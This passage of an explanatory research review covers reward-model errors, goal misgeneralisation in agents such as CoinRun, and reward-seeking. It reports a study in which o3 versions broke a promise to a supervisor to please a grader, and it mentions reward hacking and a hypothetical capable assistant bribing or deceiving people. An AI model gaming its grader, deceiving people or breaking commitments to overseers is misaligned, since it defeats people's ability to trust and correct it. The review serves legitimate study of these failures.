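Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses may not solve this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will be most accurate on the responses that are common in its data. For example, suppose people like longer responses up to 100 words and dislike any further length, but the reward model can only represent a reward that steadily rises or steadily falls with length. If the starting model mostly writes 50 to 100 words and occasionally 150, the best fit is a steady rise. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses longer, and the reward model keeps rewarding extra length beyond 100 words, even though people dislike it.

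Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, but to give more weight to responses that the current model is likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}.$$

Importance weighting gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current model is more likely to give than the starting model was. If the current model is three times as likely to give each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. In the length example, the 150-word responses would gain weight until the best fit sloped downward. The technique needs no new responses or human judgements, but it can only reweight existing data. In the two-room world, it could make the ten doorway trajectories count for more, but it would be useless if there were none.

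Refitting after every update would take too many resources, so Ackermann and colleagues work in two or three stages, each time training the language model until its progress levels off and then refitting the reward model. They compute the KL penalty against the previous stage's model, not the original one. To stand in for human judges, they used a larger reward model and measured how often it scored the trained model's response above a reference response.

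| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot responses, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot responses, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the comparisons and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

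The evidence that the full three-stage method improves results is stronger than the evidence that its corrected reward model caused most of the gain. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full improvement. The weights used to correct the reward model were also nearly equal in the language experiments. Large weights make training noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised all the weights to the power 0.001. A pair with a weight of one million would then count only about 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of one, and a further adjustment reduced the difference again. The comparison did not include a reward model refitted with equal weights, which would have shown how much the weighting contributed.

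### What theory says about reward shift

The coverage bound from offline reinforcement learning has a close equivalent for language models. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward of the current model's responses:

$$\text{gap} \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}} \times \text{(root mean square error on the comparison data)}.$$

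The prompt factor measures how much users' prompts have changed, and the policy factor measures how much the model's responses have changed. Each is the square root of an average squared probability ratio, and equals 1 if nothing has changed. Suppose medical questions made up 5% of the prompts in the comparison data but make up 50% of the prompts in use. The prompt factor is then about 2.3. If a style of response has also grown from 1% to 50% of the model's output on every prompt, the policy factor is about 5.0. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.05 on the comparison data could then grow to an average error of up to 0.58 in use.

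This helps developers decide what data to collect. They can collect comparisons on new prompts if the prompt factor is large, and comparisons of the current model's responses if the policy factor is large. Like the earlier bound, this one describes only the worst case. Developers usually cannot calculate it, because comparisons show only which response people prefer, not the true reward.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, explain how optimisation magnifies errors that look small on the original data. Ideal training with a KL penalty produces the policy

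$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where x is a prompt and response together, and the temperature β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the error makes that response about 1.6 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, but 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. A low average error on the starting model's responses therefore cannot guarantee a good policy.

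Higuchi and colleagues also study how a reward model learns which features of its input matter. In their mathematical model, the reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input, and a two-layer network has to learn that direction from examples weighted by their reward. They prove that a constant fraction of the network's units find it if the weighting temperature stays above a fixed minimum, which does not grow with the number of input dimensions. Early in training, a lower temperature could make the network concentrate on a few misleading examples with high rewards.

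Once the network has found the direction, lowering the temperature makes the policy favour higher rewards but also amplifies the remaining errors. The guarantee is weaker if the weights come from an imperfect learned reward instead of observed rewards, because training may focus on a narrow region that this reward happens to rate highly. The proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a reward with one relevant direction, so they identify a mechanism but do not measure how often it harms real language models.

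### Robots rewarded for reducing the predicted time to completion

Several recent robot systems use a learned distance as a reward. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a model that processes images and text on human demonstrations. It learned to predict the robot's next action and how many steps remain until the robot completes an instruction. If d is the predicted number of steps, o the robot's observation and g the instruction, the reward for one step is

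$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

A movement that reduces the prediction from 40 steps to 30 gives a reward of 10, and undoing it gives a reward of −10. On real robots, an episode counts as a success when the prediction falls below a small threshold. A frozen copy of the model supplies both the reward and the success signal.

Real robots that pushed blocks around a table improved from about 63% success to about 88%, with only 3% more episodes than the demonstrations for that task. The researchers then replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which appeared in none of the robot demonstrations, and success rose from about 63% to 85% in eight hours of practice. In simulation, reward models without earlier joint training on images and text led to much less improvement, so this training seems important for generalisation.

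The robot's policy begins by imitating the demonstrations that also trained the distance predictor, so it starts in familiar states. This may help explain why a frozen reward worked here but often failed in HalfCheetah. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the reward also favours states from which the demonstrators completed the task quickly, which tends to keep the robot near the demonstration data. An operator also helped by resetting the table whenever a block fell off. Even so, training beyond the point of best performance could reduce success, as in the insulin task.

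The predictor detected some failures. In one simulated run, the predicted number of steps rose when the robot dropped a peg it was about to insert into a socket. The prediction stayed high while the robot held the peg at an unsuitable angle, and fell when the robot dropped the peg again and could pick it up properly. But this run is only an illustration, and the robot could recover from the mistake. Ghasemipour and colleagues name failure states outside the demonstrations, with no examples of recovery, as a key challenge. If the predicted number of steps for such a state were too low, the robot would earn reward for reaching it. If the prediction fell below the success threshold, the system would also record the failure as a success.

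### Failures that look like progress

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models on videos of real robots. All three estimate progress towards completing a task, which is closely related to the number of steps left. ReWind learned from successful runs, in which step t of T counts as t/T complete, and from altered copies of those runs labelled as failures. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to judge the video. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

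The researchers measured how often each model ranked two runs of the same task in the same order as human evaluators. Random guessing would score 50%. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52–62% for tasks that required a tool. In one video, all three models gave high rewards even though the robot lifted a lid and knocked it against a bowl it had been told to avoid. In another, the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising while the robot spilled nuts outside a plate.

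These two mistakes need different remedies. Spilled nuts prevent the robot from completing its task, so a rising estimate of progress is wrong. Hitting the bowl, however, may not delay the lid's arrival on the table. Even a perfect estimate of the remaining steps could therefore fail to reflect the collision, and to penalise it the reward would need to measure something besides time to completion.

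A common test of progress models would not reveal either problem, because it checks only whether predictions rise in the correct order as an expert video progresses. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that correct ordering, low prediction error, agreement with human preferences, success detection and the performance of the trained policy are different properties.

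Examples of failure can help. Tian and colleagues report that GVL's rankings moved closer to people's, with fewer serious false positives, when its prompt included videos of real robot failures. *ViVa* (2026) puts failure directly into the training target, which for step t of an episode with T steps is

$$G_t = \frac{T-t}{T} + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode succeeds} \\ 1 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

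Lower values are better. Halfway through an episode, the target is 0.5 if the episode succeeds and 1.5 if it fails. On the icy ledge, where nine in ten attempts fail, failures would raise the average target by 0.9. The higher targets for failures restore the information that step-count regression discards, but only for failures that occurred in the data.

*Robometer* (2026) reports examples in which predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something, and levels off when the robot gets stuck. According to *FIERCE* (2026), Robometer learned from successful, mediocre and failed runs, but it evaluates behaviour that has already happened and does not predict whether a proposed action will fail. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) divides 29,500 annotated runs of 50 tasks into training, validation and test sets for reward models. The test runs come from the same tasks as the training runs,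 so test accuracy does not show how the models would handle a new task.

Other methods learn only from successes and limit what earns a reward. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's behaviour with one successful demonstration and rewards forward progress only when confidence in the match is high. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dream2Reward* that estimated progress can stay high after a wrong movement. Their model predicts how the scene would change next in a successful run, and the reward depends on how closely the actual change matches that prediction in direction and size. A robot that has nearly finished and then moves the wrong way should therefore lose reward immediately, even if the scene still looks almost complete. Zhang and colleagues report that one frozen reward model reduced reward hacking and improved policies in online and offline training, including on real robots.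 Because the model trained on no failures, this is evidence that a reward can remain useful in failure states absent from the demonstrations.

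## When does a wrong estimate become a wrong goal?

An agent that relies on the map distance gets stuck beside the wall, which is a capability failure. The CoinRun agent avoids enemies, jumps over obstacles and reaches the end of the level, but leaves behind the coin it was trained to collect. This is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with a formal way to distinguish it from a capability failure. They think it might be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents.

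### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Their definition compares how well two kinds of model predict the agent's path, an approach that Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018. An "agent" model moves towards some objective R. A "device" model d follows a fixed rule that links observations to actions, with no objective. Since nobody knows which objective or rule applies, the definition averages over all candidates, weighted by prior probabilities η:

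$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where τ is the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate objective.

Suppose an agent in the two-room world takes the ten-step route between the two squares that face each other across the wall's northern end. If all 51 squares are equally likely targets, and the agent model makes the best move 90% of the time, the correct target alone contributes 0.9¹⁰/51, or about 0.007, to the probability of this route. A device that moves at random would take the route about once in a million attempts, so the route is about 7,000 times more likely under the agent model. If the agent had instead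 gone back and forth between two squares for ten steps, half its moves would be wrong for any target, and its path would be about 40 times more likely under the random device.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
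| Takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new start unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition gave the right answer for all four, but this was an easy test. The device models could react only to the type of square in front of them, and the paths came from scripts, not trained networks. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers proposed a plausible goal for each trained agent and observed whether its behaviour fitted.

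### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise the agent may memorise action sequences that fail in any new setting. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Even then, the failure occurs only if the agent learns the proxy instead of the intended goal, which is more likely if the proxy is simpler or provides feedback more often.

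The researchers trained their agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Agents typically practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In CoinRun, the coin was worth 10 points and, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

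An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so any influence was weak.

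In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was no longer a cue. It then chose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Training had not determined whether colour or shape should matter, so the agent's preference for colour came from its inductive bias.

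In the last experiment, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, which delayed its reward. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display, in the corner of the screen.

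An agent can learn the proxy even if it sometimes differs from the intended goal in training. If 0.1% of CoinRun levels had the coin elsewhere, an agent that missed every one of those coins would lose only 0.01 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal when such levels are rare enough. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem.

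### The critic stopped at the wall and the actor did not

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's critic had learned the value of the coin even though its actor ran past it. They compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic predicted a high value even at an end wall with no coin beside it, which offers no reward.

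Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each part of the image affected the prediction. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to interpret, and the researchers note that the maps alone don't show whether the coin had some effect.

Both the actor and the critic largely ignored the coin, so they might have learned the same proxy. To test this, the researchers made the end wall passable. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor seeking the states that the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, or come back after going through. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so it had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

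Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. The training method helps to explain how the mismatch could last. They used PPO, a standard algorithm in which the critic affects the actor through an estimate called the advantage. Its simplest form is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which measures whether a move turned out better than the critic had predicted. Suppose a move to the right earns no reward but raises the predicted value from 8.0 to 8.5. With γ = 0.999, the advantage is about 0.49, and training makes that move more likely.

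In training, the level always ended at the wall, so "move right" and "move to the wall" called for the same actions and no reward could distinguish them. The critic's lower predictions beyond the wall never affected the actor, because no training run went there. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image, so the difference between them must have arisen in the separate layers that turn visual features into a move or a value.

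An engineer who inspected only this critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values, so a value function that passes every check does not guarantee a good policy. Their test covers one game and one training algorithm, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

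### Planners, policies and learned rewards

How much an engineer can learn from an estimate depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose a planner's distance predictor should give the distance to the coin but has learned the distance to the end wall. The planner will go to the wall and stop there. Correcting the predictor changes the planner's behaviour at once, without further training. The same applies to agents that take the action with the highest Q-value, such as the box-moving agents of Bortkiewicz and colleagues. Inspecting the estimate is therefore a good way to predict where these agents will go, although errors in a world model or an incomplete search can still change the result.

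Correcting a critic or a learned reward after training would leave the actor's behaviour unchanged, because their errors affect the actor only through training updates. An error in states that training never reached would have had no effect on the actor. But the actor may learn a habit from an early error and keep it after the critic has improved, especially if it stops visiting the states where the habit would reduce its reward.

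Some agents combine search with a trained policy, and a reader's reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) gives the example of agents like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In these agents, learned heuristics guide a search that directly maximises reward, and training then uses the search's results to improve the heuristics. An error in the value estimate can immediately change what such an agent does, and training can then carry the error into its later policy.

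### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 squares, ten squares from the goal at the east end, and always moves to the neighbouring square with the smaller estimated distance to the goal. If every estimate is five steps too high, the agent still goes straight to the goal, because the error does not change which neighbour looks closer.

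Now suppose the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 steps. At each square, the correct direction has about a 76% chance of looking better. The agent reaches the goal only if the correct direction looks better at all ten squares on the way, which happens less than 7% of the time. Otherwise it ends up going back and forth between two squares determined by chance, which is a capability failure.

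Finally, suppose the network outputs the exact distance to the west end. The estimates are wrong by 10.5 steps on average, but they are consistent with one another, so the agent walks to the west end from any starting square. A distance error produces a consistent wrong goal when the faulty estimates resemble the correct distances to some other place. Every state except that place then has a neighbour with a lower estimate, so the agent does not get stuck on the way.

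Scattered errors in a learned reward can also give an agent a stable goal. McKinney and colleagues found largely arbitrary false rewards in the outer room, but new agents trained on them learned a consistent route to the overrated squares. Scattered distance errors can have the same effect on a planner if it searches far enough ahead to escape the traps and find the state with the lowest estimate.

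### Correct feedback and a wrong goal

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the feedback rewards behaviour the designers do not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. By this standard, the retrained agents in the outer room had a specification problem, because they trained on a faulty reward. But the network that produced that reward was trained on correct comparisons and generalised badly from them. The same failure can therefore belong in either category, depending on whether one examines the agents or the reward network.

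A flight-booking assistant in Shah and colleagues' paper makes a similar mistake. It learns a reward from two of a user's past choices, scoring each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times she picked a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. The assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, which explain those choices equally well. It then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime flight at cost 4 and a night flight at cost 8. The user would score them −4 and −11, but the assistant scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight.

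Shah and colleagues' general definition does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. They count a model as capable if a small amount of extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require this capability, so it could count an agent's run to the end of the level as goal misgeneralisation even if the agent's camera could not detect coins at all. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure.

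One of their agents shows both failures. It must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode, and in training it usually has a partner that knows the order. It learns to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose wrong spheres, the agent followed it skilfully, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem.

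The penalties also show why "low reward" needs a reference point. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Missing the coin in CoinRun earns nothing, which is no worse than having no agent. By this standard, the sphere-visiting agent did harm. Falling below this baseline is not enough for a catastrophe, so they also measure how far the outcome falls towards the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences.

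Shah and colleagues give three further examples in which the training data left the goal open:

- In a gridworld with apples, monsters and shields, agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting more shields than they needed after the monsters were gone. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the proxy.
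- An agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them remained. As it became better at chopping, it cut down almost every tree, and learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not return after the last one fell, it never recovered. Continued learning can correct a wrong goal only if the damage is reversible.
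- Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, read ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables. Given a sum with no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. It learned this from the prompt alone, without any reward.

Outside such controlled examples, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. InstructGPT, an early chatbot that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. It might have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

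### Is reward itself the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a capable agent usually will not end up pursuing reward for its own sake, even if training selects for high reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would choose to have someone press its reward button rather than put the rubbish away.

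Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When the robot puts rubbish in a bin and someone presses the button, the update strengthens computations such as those for recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has not strengthened any computation for seeking the button.

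Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training world, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward itself. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but notes that the proofs assume the agent explores every option, which no real agent could do safely.

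The small agents fit this account. The CoinRun actor learned to move right, and the sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner even though it could observe the penalties. But these agents are weak evidence about more capable systems, because nothing suggests that their networks could represent the idea of a reward process. Turner limits the claim to methods like PPO that train a policy directly, and says the effect of first training a language model on text still needed analysis. Agents that search for the plan with the most reward are a clear exception.

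The case on the other side is that seeking reward works in every training environment, while most skills work in only a few. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that reward-seeking, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training favours. High reward alone therefore cannot show which of them a model has learned. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple model to study when reward-seeking would win. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about how to get reward. The expected reward in one environment is then

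$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,R_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{local}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the average rewards with and without such reasoning. The model represents p with a sigmoid curve, so the pressure on reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(R_seek − R_local). If only one attempt in 1,000 involves such reasoning, the pressure is about 250 times weaker than if half of them do. Ordinary skills may improve enough in the meantime to remove the advantage.

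If reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than ordinary skills do, each new training environment favours it further. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as either involving reward-seeking or not.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities-only reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.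 Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The later versions also sided more with the grader in coding tests with neutral choices of style. Their responses changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

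The gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often than before the fine-tuning, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also use a broader definition than Turner's. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it pleases the grader only to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Their results show that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards, but not that reward is its final goal.

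### Is "goal" a useful description?

Calling something a goal is useful if it predicts what an agent will do in new situations. The description "move right" predicts that the CoinRun actor will go through a passable wall, while "collect the coin" and "go to the wall" do not. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues for distinguishing the motivations behind behaviour because agents that act almost identically in training can produce very different outcomes in deployment. Shah and colleagues say that their definition requires only that the behaviour solve some task well, whether or not a goal exists inside the network or the model has any desire.

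The same behaviour often fits several goals, and sometimes none. A device could follow the rule "press right and jump over whatever is in the way", which also predicts that the actor will go through the wall. Whether the CoinRun actor is goal-directed under Langosco and colleagues' definition could therefore depend on which devices the definition includes and how probable it makes each one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over objectives are generally hard to define. Also, no single simple goal describes what the agents with too many shields collected. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent's goal can change with its surroundings, so a goal inferred in one test may not apply in the next.

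Researchers can compare the descriptions by finding a situation in which they predict different actions. In CoinRun, they could put a solid barrier in the actor's way and leave a detour that first leads left. An actor directed at the right-hand end should take the detour, while one that follows a simple rule of moving right would keep pushing against the barrier. The passable wall tested for a difference between two possible goals, but it could not separate a goal from a habit of moving right.

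### From small agents to advanced AI

These experiments deserve to be taken seriously because the mechanism does not depend on an agent's size. When two goals call for the same actions throughout training, an agent earns the same reward whichever it pursues, and greater skill makes the wrong goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is trained on accurate human judgements but ends up pursuing clicks on the button that accepts its code. While its abilities are limited, writing good code is the best way to get those clicks. A far more capable system might bribe or deceive people instead. Shah and colleagues consider this story implausible as written, but know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

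They also warn that many of their examples are weak evidence of how likely goal misgeneralisation is, because those examples were designed to produce it. The coin was next to the end wall in every training level, and the networks began with no knowledge of coins. A model already trained on text about coins might be more likely to learn the intended goal from the same levels. But the agent that followed a bad partner came from an existing project that was not trying to produce this failure, and Gopher still output the question "What's 6?" after training on a large amount of text.

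The o3 results extend the evidence to a much larger model and suggest that greater knowledge can introduce new proxies as well as remove old ones. The CoinRun agent could learn only from what appeared on its screen, such as walls and coins, while a language model can also learn to act on its beliefs about who is scoring it and what they reward. Those beliefs can lead to good behaviour throughout training, so developers cannot rule out this proxy just by checking that the model scores well.

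## Does more varied training fix the problem?

More varied training can fix goal misgeneralisation, but only if it includes situations where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. The original CoinRun training levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so adding more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and that larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, including where it had never encountered one in training.

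The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so the habit remains useful. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs to the end has already passed the coin.

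Very large datasets can also lack the right variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets with different-looking scenes, and the policies relied more on the scene than on the instruction.

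Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly such a dataset ties a relevant factor, such as an object's position, to an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no positions and no viewpoints, the strength of the link is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where 0 means no link and 1 means that each factor determines the other. C adds up the variety of positions and viewpoints within each sub-dataset, measured in bits. With one position and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common positions and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula. Overlap helps too: if both sub-datasets used the same mix of viewpoints, the viewpoint would carry no information about the position. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend variety within each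 sub-dataset and shared factors between them.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Designers who already know the proxy can add the right levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find them automatically. It focuses on distinguishing levels, where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal. One example is a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner.

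Let V(π; θ) be the expected value of policy π in level θ. The policy's expected regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average value over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead imagines an adversary that picks the mix of levels, Λ, on which the policy has the most regret, and looks for the policy that makes this worst case as mild as possible:

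$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the cheese in the other 99%, so its average reward is 0.99. A second mouse looks for the cheese but gets lost in 2% of levels, wherever the cheese is, so it averages 0.98. Ordinary training therefore selects the corner-seeker. But the corner-seeker's regret is 1 when the cheese is away from the corner, while the cheese-seeker's regret is 0.02 wherever the cheese is. Minimax regret training therefore selects the cheese-seeker, however rarely the cheese is away from the corner.

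Choosing training levels by regret works better here than choosing those where the agent gets the least reward. An adversary that selects for low reward can pick mazes in which walls block off the cheese. The agent learns nothing from these mazes, and their regret is zero because no policy could do better. When the researchers tried selecting for low reward in the corner maze, unsolvable levels typically made up about 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels. The agents trained this way performed badly even in ordinary levels.

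### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves one result about each objective, assuming that training finds a policy within a tolerance ε of the best score. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. In each distinguishing level, a policy that is perfect at the proxy can lose more than C.

If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes ordinary training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best possible value there by more than βC. With α and ε both 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such a policy, but inductive bias determines which of the acceptable policies training finds.

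Under minimax regret, every policy within ε of the best score is also within ε of the best possible value in deployment, whatever α and β are. The best achievable worst-case regret is zero, because the policy can see which level it is in and could act optimally in each. A policy within ε of the best score therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix. Conversely, only policies within ε of the minimax regret optimum stay within ε of the best value on every possible mix of levels.

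This guarantee rests on several idealised assumptions:

- The adversary must find the worst levels. If it comes only within η of the worst, the guaranteed loss rises from ε to ε + η.
- Developers must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them. They do not need to know the proxy or recognise those levels in advance.
- The reward must be correct in those levels.
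- The policy must be able to observe everything that matters about the level.

The last assumption matters because hidden information makes some regret unavoidable. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. If the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5. If this is the worst case, reducing regret below 0.5 elsewhere does not improve the minimax regret objective, even in mazes where the agent can see the cheese. The paper notes that a refined objective could fix this by continuing to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

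### Searching for levels in three gridworlds

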